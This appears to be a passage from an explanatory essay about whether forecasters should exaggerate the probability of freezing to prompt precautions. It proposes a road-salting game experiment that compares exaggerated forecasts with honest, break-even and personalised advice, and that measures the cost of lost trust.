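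The advice in these experiments came from an unfamiliar computer. People may take more notice of a forecaster they know, or of advice based on losses they have stated themselves. A public service could ask each user once what a precaution costs and what loss it would prevent, then send everyone the same honest probability with a recommendation based on their own answers. If users still waited too long to act, a well-meaning forecaster would still have a reason to exaggerate the probability, despite the better advice.

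### An experiment to compare the remedies

A new version of the salting game could compare exaggeration with honest alternatives. On a day with a 20% chance of freezing, players would see one of the following.

| Group | What players see |
|---|---|
| Number only | 20% |
| Break-even | 20%, and the chance above which salting pays for them |
| Advice | 20%, and a recommendation based on their own costs |
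| Exaggeration | 50%, as on every day with a chance between 17% and 50% |

Half of each group would face the usual $6,000 penalty and the other half a $2,500 penalty. With the smaller penalty, salting would be worth its cost only when the probability was above 40%. Players facing that penalty would be in the builder's position, and their results would show how much money the exaggeration costs people who should wait.

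On some days, players would also estimate the chance of freezing and the lowest chance at which salting would be worth the cost to them. If a player with the larger penalty answers 20% and 17% but leaves the road unsalted, she has believed the forecast and understood her losses but made the wrong choice. If she puts the chance of freezing at 8%, the forecaster needs to make the forecast more believable. If she puts the break-even point at 50%, he needs to explain the costs.

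The game would have to last long enough for players to notice the exaggeration by comparing the forecasts with the weather. Halfway through, the experimenter would tell some of the exaggeration group what the forecaster had done and give them honest numbers from then on. If they then did worse than players who had seen honest numbers throughout, the difference would measure the harm from lost trust. The case for well-meant misreporting would be strong if the exaggeration group still had the lowest total loss after including that harm and the results of players with the smaller penalty. If the break-even or advice group did as well, the forecaster could get the same benefit without misreporting.
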